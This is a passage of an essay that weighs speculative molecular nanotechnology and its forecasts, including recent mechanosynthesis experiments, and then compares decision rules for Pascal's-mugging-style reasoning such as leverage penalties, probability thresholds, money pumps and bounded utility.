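Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering, which means using known physical law to work out what a technology could do, without predicting when anyone will build it. He never claimed that anyone could build an assembler from his designs straight away. He takes Konstantin Tsiolkovsky as his model, who used the method about a century ago to show that rockets could take people beyond the Earth.

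Szabo had once defended the same method in *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994). He compared it to theoretical computer science, which works out what is easy, hard or impossible and leaves construction to others. He wrote that nanotechnology needed no new scientific discoveries and that computer simulations could show with "reasonable confidence" that a machine would work. He argued that projections more than fifty years ahead were at best nonsense if they left out such results. By 2007 he wanted a plan of experiments before anyone relied on the designs.

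Yudkowsky took a position between the two in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*. He sided with Drexler against people who call nanotechnology pseudoscience because nobody has seen a nanofactory (a factory that assembles products from individual molecules). Nobody had seen a powered aeroplane fly before the Wright brothers' did, either. "All flying machines crash" fitted every observation until then, but a quantitative theory of aerodynamics that explained the crashes would also have predicted that the Wrights' machine would fly. Similarly, someone who says a simulated molecular gear would behave differently in reality has to find a flaw in the simulation or propose new physics.

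Yudkowsky didn't think this made belief in nanofactories scientific. Nobody has calculated, atom by atom, how a whole nanofactory would be built and behave, and the abstract argument for one could contain a mistake. He called the belief "merely rational", a best guess from what scientists already know. One reader objected that Drexler applies scaling laws to kinds of machines that nobody has measured experimentally.

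Szabo could accept nearly all of Yudkowsky's essay, because it criticizes people who declare nanomachines impossible on a whim, and Szabo never did that. The two differ over how much anyone should stake on a best guess, which the essay doesn't discuss.

### Ten ways to build each part

Any early design for an assembler will almost certainly contain mistakes. Some critics conclude that such designs are worthless, because one hidden flaw could ruin the whole machine. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reply in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that engineers who find a flaw can usually do the same job another way.

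They give an example from Drexler of a machine with five essential parts: a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall. Engineers have ten ideas for each part, and each idea has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. All ten ideas for one part fail with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the chance that every part has at least one workable version is

(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.995.

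The machine is almost certain to be possible, even though each idea is no better than a coin toss.

The result depends heavily on the 50 per cent figure. If each idea has only a 10 per cent chance, the result falls to (1 − 0.9¹⁰)⁵, or about 12 per cent. The assumption of independence matters even more. If there is a 40 per cent chance that some common obstacle defeats all ten motors, the chance of a working machine can't exceed 60 per cent, however many more motors the engineers think of. Mechanosynthesis could be such an obstacle, because every part of the machine has to be made with it.

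Freitas and Merkle answer that there are many possible reactions too. If none of them can produce stiff, diamond-like hydrocarbons, designers can try other stiff materials, using the rest of the periodic table. This is a fair reason for optimism, but it also makes the proposal harder to refute. They write that the plan for a molecular arm would fail only if *every* possible arm proved infeasible, and nobody can test them all. To satisfy Szabo, designers would have to name their alternatives in advance, so that a run of failures would count against the proposal.

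### Untestable, untested and overdue

No experiment can refute the claim that someone will eventually find a way to build an assembler. A working assembler would prove it, but after any failure a defender can say that people should keep looking.

Anyone with the right microscope could easily check whether a particular molecule will leave two carbon atoms at a chosen spot on a silicon surface. Until someone does, the claim that it will is untested rather than untestable, and the reasons may be unrelated to whether it is true. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) reports that the planners of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, set up in 2000, wanted researchers to build large structures "atom by atom". Once the programme was running, it defined nanotechnology as nearly any work on matter between 1 and 100 nanometres, so makers of fine powders and coatings could apply for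 the money. Mechanosynthesis therefore lacked results partly because few researchers had attempted it.

A forecast with a date is also easy to refute, but its author can choose a later date. How much the failure matters depends on what else the author believed. Suppose someone gave a 50 per cent chance to nanofactories arriving by 2015, 30 per cent to their arriving later and 20 per cent to their never arriving. When 2015 passes without them, the same person should give 60 per cent to a later arrival and 40 per cent to never. The missed date has doubled the probability that nanofactories will never arrive, although their arrival is still more likely than not. An author who changes the date without also becoming less confident that nanofactories will ever arrive has ignored this evidence.

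### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known attempt to show that assemblers are impossible came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them all. He said these fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

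Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler replied that his assemblers would work without such fingers, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley then asked whether the assemblers would use enzymes. If so, he said, they would need water, and he didn't see how they could make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither water nor enzymes, but would mechanically guide reactive molecules into place. Neither could point to an experiment that settled the question.

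Some of Drexler's defenders feel that Smalley made up an unworkable machine and then refuted it. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* mentions this complaint and raises more specific objections to microscopic self-copying machines. Most 3D printers melt their material, for example, but very small machines can't keep one part much hotter than another. A machine made largely of a rare material would also have trouble copying itself in the wild, where a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Engineers can check objections like these against known physics, and may be able to design around them.

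In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence for Congress. It accepted that people could do theoretical calculations about such manufacturing systems, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the systems would carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theory. Szabo asked for something very similar a few months later.

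### Carbon on silicon

The experiments came slowly. In May and June 2026, CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, released two papers on mechanosynthesis that list Freitas and Merkle among their authors.

The researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally images a surface by moving a sharp tip across it. They reversed the arrangement, so that molecules standing on a surface act as the tips. The researchers move a chip with a flat silicon face above these molecules and build on that face. Each molecule is a cage on three legs, with a pair of carbon atoms on top and an iodine atom as a protective cap.

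Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon on the chip in four steps at 4 kelvin, or about −269 °C:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip's protective coating, which left two reactive silicon atoms at the chosen spot.
2. They used a voltage to knock the iodine cap off a molecule.
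3. They switched the voltage off and brought the chip towards the molecule, going 50 picometres deeper with each attempt, until a carbon atom bonded to the silicon.
4. They pulled the chip away. The bond between the carbon pair and the rest of the molecule broke, and the pair stayed on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team then arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also added new pairs to old ones to make chains of four atoms.

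In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues tried the same molecule on bare silicon, without preparing a site first. It delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many cases it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The carbon pair hangs from a germanium atom, and calculations showed that this bond was almost exactly as strong as the new one to the silicon, so it was hard to predict which would break. The team therefore replaced the germanium with carbon, which forms a stronger bond, and shortened the molecule's legs. They expected the new molecule to mostly remove silicon, and it removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

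This is the sort of experiment that Szabo wanted, because the researchers predicted what a change in the design would do and the prediction could have failed. The results still call for caution, because both papers are preprints from one company and the teams identified the structures partly by comparing microscope images with simulations. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent.

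These results are also very far from a factory. Cowie and colleagues built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, each with a success rate between 84 and 97 per cent. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all four steps succeed about 70 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, a hundred steps would all succeed about 5 per cent of the time. An even chance of placing Szabo's 10 million atoms in pairs without a mistake would require a failure rate of about one in 7 million per step. Corrections would help, and Blue and colleagues have already used their molecule to pick up stray silicon atoms. But Drexler's desktop factory is supposed to make 10 kilograms of products in hours, and 10 kilograms of carbon contain about 5 × 10²⁶ atoms.

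Chemists and biologists have made progress by other routes. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Bernard Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecules whose movements chemists can control. Biologists can design new proteins. A human ribosome joins amino acids about 300 times faster than a tabletop machine. However, Works in Progress points out that a natural example proves less than it seems to. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but machines that fly like birds are far less capable than aeroplanes. Molecular machines made of diamond may have undiscovered limits.

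### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky has used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for microscopic machines that a superintelligent AI might invent and use to kill everyone. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the physicist who writes as titotal (2023) could find no scientific use of the phrase. The nearest real field was the mechanosynthesis of diamond-like materials, so titotal reviewed its progress.

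The main effort was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. The group's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the goal as a compact factory that could turn simple hydrocarbons such as propane into large products with every atom in place. The plan had four stages: make mechanosynthesis work, use it to assemble complex structures, run many such operations in parallel, and build a nanofactory. The group expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have factories on the market by 2030. In 2023, titotal found that all of the group's listed publications were theoretical or computational and judged the field "fairly dead".

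That verdict was premature, though the plan is still far behind schedule. The 2026 experiments belong to the first stage and perhaps the beginning of the second. The group had much less money than it wanted, so its slow progress is only weak evidence that the chemistry is impossible.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's scenario replied that the slow progress of a few human researchers is little evidence of what a superintelligence could do. This may be true, but nobody can test it until a superintelligence exists, so it is the kind of claim that Szabo would leave out. They also said that the bacteria were only an example, since a superintelligence would have other ways to kill people. One critic answered with a story about Alice, who warns that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows her that the boilers are fine, she says that the ship will hit a sandbank instead.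 Alice could still be right, but her listeners should be somewhat less worried than before. Likewise, if molecular nanotechnology fails, a dictator might conquer the world by other means, but the total probability of a world dictatorship should still go down.

### Forecasts and their record

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, written 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, the economist Robin Hanson agrees that physical law allows full molecular manufacturing but objects that Drexler gives no reason to expect it suddenly. The technology could let people do many things quickly, but that doesn't mean they will get it quickly. Modern jets can circle the world fast, yet the first country with any industry could not take over the world. If nanotechnology arrives gradually, rivals have time to respond at each stage, and one state is less likely to gain the sudden military advantage that Drexler fears.

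Hanson guessed that engineers had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance in those 27 years, with no noticeable acceleration. At a steady pace, that leaves 63 to 243 years, which he gave as one to three centuries. A commenter accepted this for human researchers but expected much faster progress if advanced AI did a large part of the work.

Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of a nanotechnological war before 2015 is the clearest failure. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person whose opinions he doesn't share. That is an honest response, but the subject's record still includes confident dates from well-informed people.

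In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates were a 25 per cent chance that molecular nanotechnology weapons would kill at least a million people before 2100, and a 5 per cent chance that they would cause human extinction. Participants were as worried about these weapons as about superintelligent AI, but put the chance of extinction through a nanotechnology accident at 0.5 per cent. The survey was informal and the participants had chosen to attend such a conference, so the figures are better evidence of what this group believed than of how large the risk is.

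| Date | Forecast | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky: a war with nanotechnology before 2015 | Wrong |
| 2000s | Nanofactory Collaboration: three of four stages complete by 2023 | Wrong |
| 2000s | Nanofactory Collaboration: factories on the market by 2030 | Far behind schedule |
| 2008 | Oxford survey: 5 per cent chance of extinction through nanotechnology weapons before 2100 | Open |
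| 2013 | Hanson: full nanotechnology in one to three centuries | Open |

The two forecasts that have clearly failed both predicted much faster progress than occurred. The open ones are safer partly because they cover such long periods that nobody will be able to check them soon. Other forecasts include a condition that makes them hard to refute. The engineer J. Storrs Hall thinks that nanotechnology could give people unimaginably high living standards within a decade or two, given "the proper urgency". If this doesn't happen, he can say that the work wasn't pursued urgently enough.

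### Whether ignoring a scenario is a bet

Szabo's rule concerns how people should act. It doesn't require them to assign untestable scenarios a probability of zero, so it avoids the problem that no evidence can raise a probability from zero. But actions also imply probabilities. If a risk-neutral government turns down a $1 million programme that might prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it acts as though the programme has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. The fact that nobody can test the scenario isn't evidence that the chance is that low, so the government also takes a gamble by refusing.

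Szabo seems to have agreed when he was younger. He attacked fifty-year projections that left nanotechnology out, arguing that leaving it out amounts to assuming it won't matter.

Waiting for evidence can also mean acting too late. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, accept that molecular manufacturing "may not be feasible" but argue that people should study its effects anyway. Governments can steer a technology most easily while it is young, before institutions and careers depend on it, but this is also when they know least about it. Umbrello and Baum add that the stakes are high enough to justify attention even if the technology is unlikely. That second reason won't persuade Szabo, since it is the expected-value argument he objects to. The first is stronger because it still applies when the stakes are modest.

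The same argument applies to hopes as well as fears. Works in Progress supposes that nanotechnology has a 1 per cent chance of doubling the world's output, and concludes that bringing it forward by a year is worth about a trillion dollars. Someone who worries about a nanotechnological dictator could use an equally rough estimate to justify delaying it by a year. Umbrello and Baum notice this problem with the precautionary principle, which might lead governments to discourage the research until they know it can't cause a catastrophe, or to encourage it because it could help prevent others. Szabo's rule looks most sensible here, because ignoring the scenario and acting on it are both risky, and a government may have no idea which is better.

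Some ethicists would go further and stop discussing such futures. They fear the discussion makes speculative scenarios more credible and takes attention away from nanotechnology that already exists. Umbrello and Baum's own study suggests that discussion need not have these effects. They sort the possible effects of nanotechnology into wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel, and judge whether each is likely to be good or bad without quantifying any of them. They lean towards expecting a net benefit, mostly for environmental reasons, but say they can't be sure.

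A reader of Szabo's post suggested applying his rule less drastically, by separating the parts of a proposal that people can test from the parts they can't, and betting only on the latter. The riskiest-looking part of one plan for a Mars mission was making fuel for the return journey on the planet, but that turned out to be very easy to test on Earth. In the dictator scenario, chemists are already testing mechanosynthesis, and engineers can test self-copying once they have machines complex enough to try it. People will be able to see if progress suddenly speeds up, but they can't test whether the regime would last. A government could reasonably pay for the experiments now and put off expensive precautions until some experiments succeed, provided that success doesn't come too suddenly for it to act.

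### Stories for underwriters

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors propose a way to reason about disasters that have never happened, with extreme risks from AI in mind (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues 2025, *Dark Speculation*). They sort possible disasters into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Analysts who rely on experience see only the first group. Carpenter and his colleagues would move disasters from the third group to the second by writing detailed stories about how those disasters could happen.

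One team writes a story in which each event leads to the next through the actions of particular people or machines. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such a disaster would occur and how much damage it would do. The organizers publish the story with a revised estimate of the total risk, and the process starts again. As a partial precedent, the United States government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks at a specified place and time. However, those insurers mainly estimate the size of the losses, and estimating the frequency is the harder half of the proposal.

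The expected yearly loss from one type of disaster is λ × ξ, where λ is the number of times it occurs per year and ξ is the average damage. An analyst who doesn't speculate might still happen to think of it, with probability π, and will underestimate the loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

on average. Suppose that a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and happens once in a thousand years, so that the expected loss is $1 billion a year. An analyst with a 20 per cent chance of thinking of it underestimates the risk by $800 million a year. But this is an underestimate only by comparison with the underwriters' own figures. If they have made up λ, the formula shows how far the analyst is from a made-up number.

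Carpenter and colleagues admit that nobody can check the underwriters' estimates against a disaster that hasn't happened, and that anxious underwriters could exaggerate the risk. They therefore want to keep the underwriters separate from the writers, so that the underwriters can tell the writers when a frightening story has almost no chance of coming true. This works only if the underwriters lower their frequency estimates fast enough as the stories become more extreme. Bostrom's Pascal failed to do this when the mugger kept raising the reward.

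A detailed story with clear causes shows where someone could step in to prevent the disaster, which may be useful even if its probability is unknown. It also gives critics particular steps to attack, much as Szabo wanted designers to do with their uncertainties. But each extra detail can only make a story less probable, while often making it more convincing. Underwriters would have to consider many such stories before they could estimate the total risk.

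The mathematics also assumes that the average loss from each type of disaster is finite. Insurers can usually assume this because a disaster can affect only so much property and so many policyholders. The assumption rules out an endless series of ever larger and less probable disasters whose expected loss is not finite, but it does not rule out a dictatorship that destroys the value of 10¹⁶ future lives.

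## The case that such reasoning can be exploited, and the rules meant to prevent it

Carpenter's underwriters would price disaster stories that other people write. Most donors have no underwriter, and they usually hear about a speculative danger from someone who wants money to prevent it and can easily describe larger stakes.

The thief in Pascal's mugging wanted only a few dollars, but Gwern points out in *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* that the thief could get essentially anything. He could ask his victim to join a cult, spend a lifetime searching the Bible for hidden messages or help bomb some buildings. He could also repeat the offer until the victim had nothing left.

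The philosopher Petra Kosonen opens her thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), with a dialogue about an offer of this kind. Satan will flip a biased coin for Pascal. If it lands heads, he will create an unimaginable number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which Satan will return with the same offer. He can repeat the offer 20 million times before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and the coin will almost certainly never land heads. When Satan admits that the odds are worse than he first said, he adds more planets. Pascal accepts, and by his own rule he is right to accept every time.

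An exploiter may also use such reasoning to stop someone from acting. In *Pascal's reverse-mugging*, a stranger claims to own the apples on a tree in a public park and says that he will create and kill 3↑↑↑3 people if Pascal takes one. Someone could similarly invoke the risk of a dictator with advanced nanotechnology to talk a government out of funding a branch of chemistry.

### Fraud, selection and self-deception

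Szabo called such appeals scams, but the people who make them aren't necessarily lying. When they are, donors can use the ordinary defences against fraud, such as checking credentials and financial accounts.

Those checks don't help if everyone is honest. Suppose a thousand groups each sincerely warn of a different danger, and donors give to whichever danger has the highest expected harm. Groups that warn of smaller dangers run out of money. After a few years, most of the remaining groups warn of enormous dangers, even though nobody has lied or exaggerated. They survived because of the size of the stakes, so their survival is little evidence that the dangers are real.

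Self-deception is harder to detect. An advocate whose salary and friendships depend on a scenario has reasons to overlook objections to it, and will pass any test of sincerity. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky argues against concluding that people who think they are averting a catastrophe are probably deluded, because anyone who applies this to themselves can never recover from it. To them, every new argument that the danger is real might be more delusion. Suspicion of self-deception is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't depend on the scenario, but not a reason to ignore that evidence when it arrives.

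### A reputation for paying

*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a forum post that surveys possible rules, notes that even someone who follows expected value has a reason not to pay a literal mugger, because paying would encourage others. Suppose one of a thousand petitioners is honest. If a million more frauds turn up after hearing that a donor pays, the honest share falls to about one in a million.

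This is less decisive than it sounds. The probability has fallen by a factor of a thousand, but the frauds can describe stakes a thousand times larger, and the honest petitioner still gets paid. A policy of paying clearly fails if the donor runs out of money before reaching the honest petitioner. It also fails if the danger exists only because the donor pays, as with a mugger who has no reason to threaten someone known to refuse.

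Whether a danger is real usually doesn't depend on the reputation of the people who fund work on it. Refusing to fund astronomers, for example, doesn't change an asteroid's course. If a retired chemist with nothing to sell published a calculation showing that one state could soon build self-copying weapons factories, nobody could dismiss it by pointing to her motives. An advocate's motive to exaggerate makes their word less reliable as evidence, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

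Donors therefore need a way to judge both the scenarios and the people who describe them. A hypothetical example helps compare the proposed rules. An institute asks for $1 million for a project that, it claims, has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting a lasting world dictatorship built on nanotechnology. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the project would save 10⁷ lives in expectation. Saving that many through ordinary charity, at $3,000 a life, would cost $30 billion, and the same $1 million would save only about 333 people. If the donor hesitates, the institute can switch to Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives.

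### The leverage penalty

When Yudkowsky first described the mugging, Hanson replied that a random stranger's claimed powers probably have little to do with whether vast numbers of people get hurt. This became the leverage penalty, which lowers the prior probability of being able to affect N people in proportion to N. *Pascal's Muggle* explains that if one person alone decides the fate of N people, nearly everyone in that situation is one of the N. Someone who knows nothing about their own position should therefore put their chance of being the one who decides at about 1/N.

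The expected number of lives is then N × 1/N = 1, whatever N is. Before the donor looks at any evidence, the institute's project is worth one life, or $3,000. Switching from 10¹⁶ lives to 10⁵² does not raise that value.

This value rises in proportion to the strength of the evidence for the institute's claim. Evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false makes the project worth about 1,000 lives, which beats ordinary charity. To justify the one-in-a-billion figure, the evidence must favour the claim by 10⁷ to one, or about 23 bits, where each bit doubles the odds.

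The more lives someone claims to affect, the more evidence the claim needs. Yudkowsky's figure for 10⁵⁰ lives is 166 bits, since 2¹⁶⁶ is about 10⁵⁰. It is hard for an argument to supply that much evidence, because one mistake could undermine all of its steps, but the senses can supply it easily. Yudkowsky imagines a universe with room for 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, whose fate depends on the 10¹¹ people who have lived on Earth so far. He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits to overcome. He argues that looking around an ordinary room provides enough evidence if hardly anyone except those early humans ever has such an experience.

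This answers one of Gwern's objections, that the penalty would make people absurdly pessimistic about affecting future generations, for instance by limiting global warming. But it also allows enormous expected values again. Once people know that they live early in history, the only improbable thing left is being the decisive person among 10¹¹ early humans. That probability is 10⁻¹¹ whether the future holds 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵², and with 10⁵² lives the expected value is 10⁵² × 10⁻¹¹ = 10⁴¹ lives. The penalty therefore works much better against a mugger from another universe than against Bostrom's argument. Yudkowsky would probably not mind, since he thinks that people alive now should expect to have many opportunities to affect enormous numbers of others. He also warns that applying the penalty to real charities is probably a bad idea.

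When the stakes are larger still, the penalty can make strong evidence useless. Yudkowsky's stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) for $5. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes roughly 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, far more than anyone could take in in a lifetime. The stranger tears open the sky to reveal a portal edged with blue fire. His target, the "Muggle" of the title (J. K. Rowling's word for a person without magic), concedes that the stranger has remarkable powers but is still certain he won't save a googolplex of people.

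A few days later, a colleague of the Muggle's finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people. The Muggle has to reject them, because if they were true, people alive today would have too much influence.

Yudkowsky suggests a partial escape, in which the target hands over the $5 while remaining almost certain that the stranger is lying. If the portal is a billion times more likely to appear when the stranger is honest, seeing it raises the expected benefit from one life to a billion. Yudkowsky finds this solution suspiciously clever. If he saw the portal himself, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and rethink it, although he admits that a perfectly consistent reasoner wouldn't do that.

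The penalty also leaves its user open to small requests. If every incredible promise is worth one life, then any that costs less than $3,000 is a bargain. The institute can't get $1 million for one scenario, but a thousand institutes can each get $1,000 for a scenario of their own. In Yudkowsky's version, the target haggles the stranger down to a penny. Gwern claims that a proportional penalty treats 2,000 demands for a penny the same as one demand for $20, but this seems wrong, because each promise is worth one life whatever it costs.

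Yudkowsky combines the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty, so that most promises are worth much less than one life before any evidence comes in. Without the complexity penalty, the total over all possible promises would be 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

### The threshold rule

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes that people treat probabilities below some very small threshold as zero when they make decisions, whatever the stakes. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. The rule applies only to decisions, so people can still believe that a discounted outcome is possible, and new evidence can raise its probability above the threshold.

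The proposed thresholds vary enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such men don't worry about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* objects that what people ignore doesn't settle what they *should* ignore. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen also cites Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 and Monton's of 1 in 2 quadrillion, which Monton regards as partly a matter of personal choice. Buffon's threshold would justify refusing the institute, but Monton's wouldn't, because the institute's one-in-a-billion chance is two million times higher than his threshold.

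A fraud can also exploit a fixed threshold by claiming a probability just above it. If donors ignore chances below one in a million, the institute can say that its chance is one in 900,000, and nobody has the evidence to prove it wrong.

The rule has a more basic problem, which is that the result depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Suppose the risk of a nanotechnological dictatorship is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than a one-in-a-million threshold. An analyst lists 10 states that might be responsible, 50 years in which it might happen and 20 designs for the factories, which makes 10,000 detailed versions. If they are equally likely, the probability of each is

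1/1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

Every version is now below the threshold, so a donor who considers them one at a time ignores the whole risk, even though nobody has learned anything that makes it less likely. Kosonen makes the same point with a pandemic that wipes out humanity between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. The institute can also do the reverse and combine its scenario with every other route to tyranny until the total probability passes the threshold.

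One repair is to treat outcomes as the same if they are equally good. But each extra second of ordinary life might add a little value, in which case the 10,000 versions all count as different. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game whose outcomes clearly differ in value. It pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 to some large number. If the highest prize is $998, there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes, only one of which loses money, and the average prize is about $500. The game is obviously worth playing, yet someone who ignores chances of 1 in 1,000 would ignore every outcome and have no values to add up.

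The philosopher Nicholas Smith lets the threshold vary between decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this means nobody has to ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events. But someone still has to choose each threshold, and whoever frames the decision may be able to influence that choice.

Tail discounting, a more careful version of the rule, ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. The 10,000 versions of the dictatorship sit close together, so splitting the risk among them no longer makes it disappear. But tail discounting may not justify rejecting the institute's request either. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, and extinction is slightly worse than the dictatorship, then the dictatorship isn't at the extreme end, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of it counts in full.

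A donor could instead ignore any sufficiently improbable situation in which their own contribution makes the difference. Kosonen considers this the strongest threshold argument against working to prevent existential catastrophes, but it has the same problem with pooled effort that Wiblin found in any cut-off. If ten million launchers each have an independent 1 in 2 million chance of stopping an asteroid, firing them all would work over 99 per cent of the time, but operators who each ignore chances below one in a million would not fire.

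Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore an outcome also stop caring about changes to it. Someone who ignores a 1 in 2 million chance of dictatorship won't spend a dollar to make that chance a thousand times smaller. They also won't care whether the regime would last for a century or a million years.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* recommends a narrower rule that distinguishes known chances from guesses. A one-in-a-billion chance in a fair lottery is a fact about the lottery. The institute's one in a billion reflects uncertainty about how the world works, and the evidence may be too coarse to distinguish it from zero, so the case for rounding it down is stronger. This version of the rule seems to me the most promising for speculative scenarios because it targets the lack of evidence that makes exploitation possible,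 though it still needs a threshold.

### Trades that end in a sure loss

A money pump is a series of trades that a person makes willingly but that is certain to leave them worse off. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a simple example. Someone who has A prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. They swap A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small fee to swap B for A, so they end up with what they started with, minus the fee.

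Threshold rules can have the same result. Suppose a broker offers a donor $1 to accept an extra 1 in 2 million chance of a lasting dictatorship. The donor ignores chances below one in a million, and so takes the dollar. After 2,000 of these trades, the donor has $2,000 and the risk has gone up by about 1 in 1,000. That is above the donor's threshold, so the donor agrees when the broker offers to cancel all the trades for $1 million. The risk is then back where it started, and the donor has lost $998,000.

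Nobody trades small chances of dictatorship for a dollar each, but a government could do something similar by approving 2,000 surveillance projects, each with a negligible chance of making a tyranny permanent.

Gwern describes a game that doesn't require swaps. Someone who treats a 1 in 20 chance as zero is offered repeated rolls of a 20-sided die. They win a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and lose everything they own on a 20. They would keep playing because they ignore the chance of losing, but they have about a 64 per cent chance of ruin within 20 rolls. Someone with a lower threshold could be exploited in the same way using a die with more sides.

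The donor could avoid the broker's trap by adding up the trades before judging them. But *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that threshold rules have another weakness. They violate Independence, a principle which implies that if X is better than Y, a 10 per cent chance of X is better than a 10 per cent chance of Y.

Let X be a 1 in 500,000 chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives, and let Y be saving a million people for certain. A donor who treats probabilities below one in a million as zero prefers X to Y. But a 10 per cent chance of X gives only a 1 in 5 million chance of saving anyone, so the same donor prefers a 10 per cent chance of Y.

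Suppose the donor starts with a 10 per cent chance of X. They will pay a small fee to swap it for a 10 per cent chance of Y. Someone then draws lots to decide whether the chance comes up. If it doesn't, the donor has paid the fee for nothing. If it does, the donor is certain to get Y but prefers X, so they pay another fee to swap back. Either way, they end up with what they would have had without paying. A donor who uses tail discounting can be exploited in the same way.

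A donor who foresees the money pump could resolve not to make the second swap. Kosonen considers several such responses and concludes that the money pump still makes threshold rules less plausible. Cibinel (2023), in *A Dilemma for Nicolausian Discounting*, argues that any precise version of the rule either still leads to fanatical conclusions or produces circular preferences like those in Gustafsson's example, and that varying the threshold doesn't help.

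### A limit on value

Another way to stop the stakes from growing is to put a limit on how much any outcome can be worth. For example, the value of saving n lives could be

V(n) = L × (1 − e^(−n/L)),

where L is the limit. When n is much smaller than L, V(n) is almost exactly n. As n grows, V(n) approaches L without ever reaching it.

If the limit L is 10¹² lives, the institute's 10¹⁶ lives count as only 10¹², and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them is worth 1,000 lives. Ordinary charity would save 333, so the donor should pay. If L is 10¹¹, the same chance is worth only 100 lives, so the donor should refuse. Both answers stay the same if the institute claims 10⁵² lives instead, but nobody has a good way to choose between the two limits.

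Near the limit, even huge gains add almost no value, which leads to strange choices. With L at 10¹², saving 10¹³ lives achieves 99.995 per cent of the greatest possible value. The donor would therefore refuse to lower the chance of success by 1 in 20,000, even if success would then save 10⁵² lives instead of 10¹³. Gwern imagines an immortal being with a strict limit on how much pleasure counts. Once it reached that limit, nothing it did could matter to it, so it might stop moving and starve.

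A limit on how bad things can get is worse. Suppose the same formula applies to suffering and a regime has already made 10¹³ people miserable. Making another 20,000 people miserable would then count for less than the misery of the first victim. Someone using this formula would accept a great deal of extra suffering in return for very little.

Limiting value has the advantage that people can still maximize expected utility, so the money pumps that exploit threshold rules don't work against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the best-known sets of axioms for expected utility require a limit. But in her thesis, Kosonen shows that a limit conflicts with the view that value adds up across people. Someone who combines the two will sometimes choose a gamble that is worse for some people and better for nobody.

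A commenter on *Thresholds for Pascal’s Mugging* suggested limiting the payment instead, using the Kelly criterion, which gamblers use to decide how much to stake. If a bet pays k times the stake with probability p, they should stake a fraction

p − (1 − p)/k

of their wealth, which is always less than p. A donor with $1 billion would then stake less than $1 on a one-in-a-billion chance. Another commenter replied that this works for promises but not for threats. The Kelly criterion treats losing nearly everything as almost infinitely bad, so its user might pay 90 per cent of their wealth to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing practically all of it. A mugger would only have to switch from promises to threats.

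### Stochastic dominance

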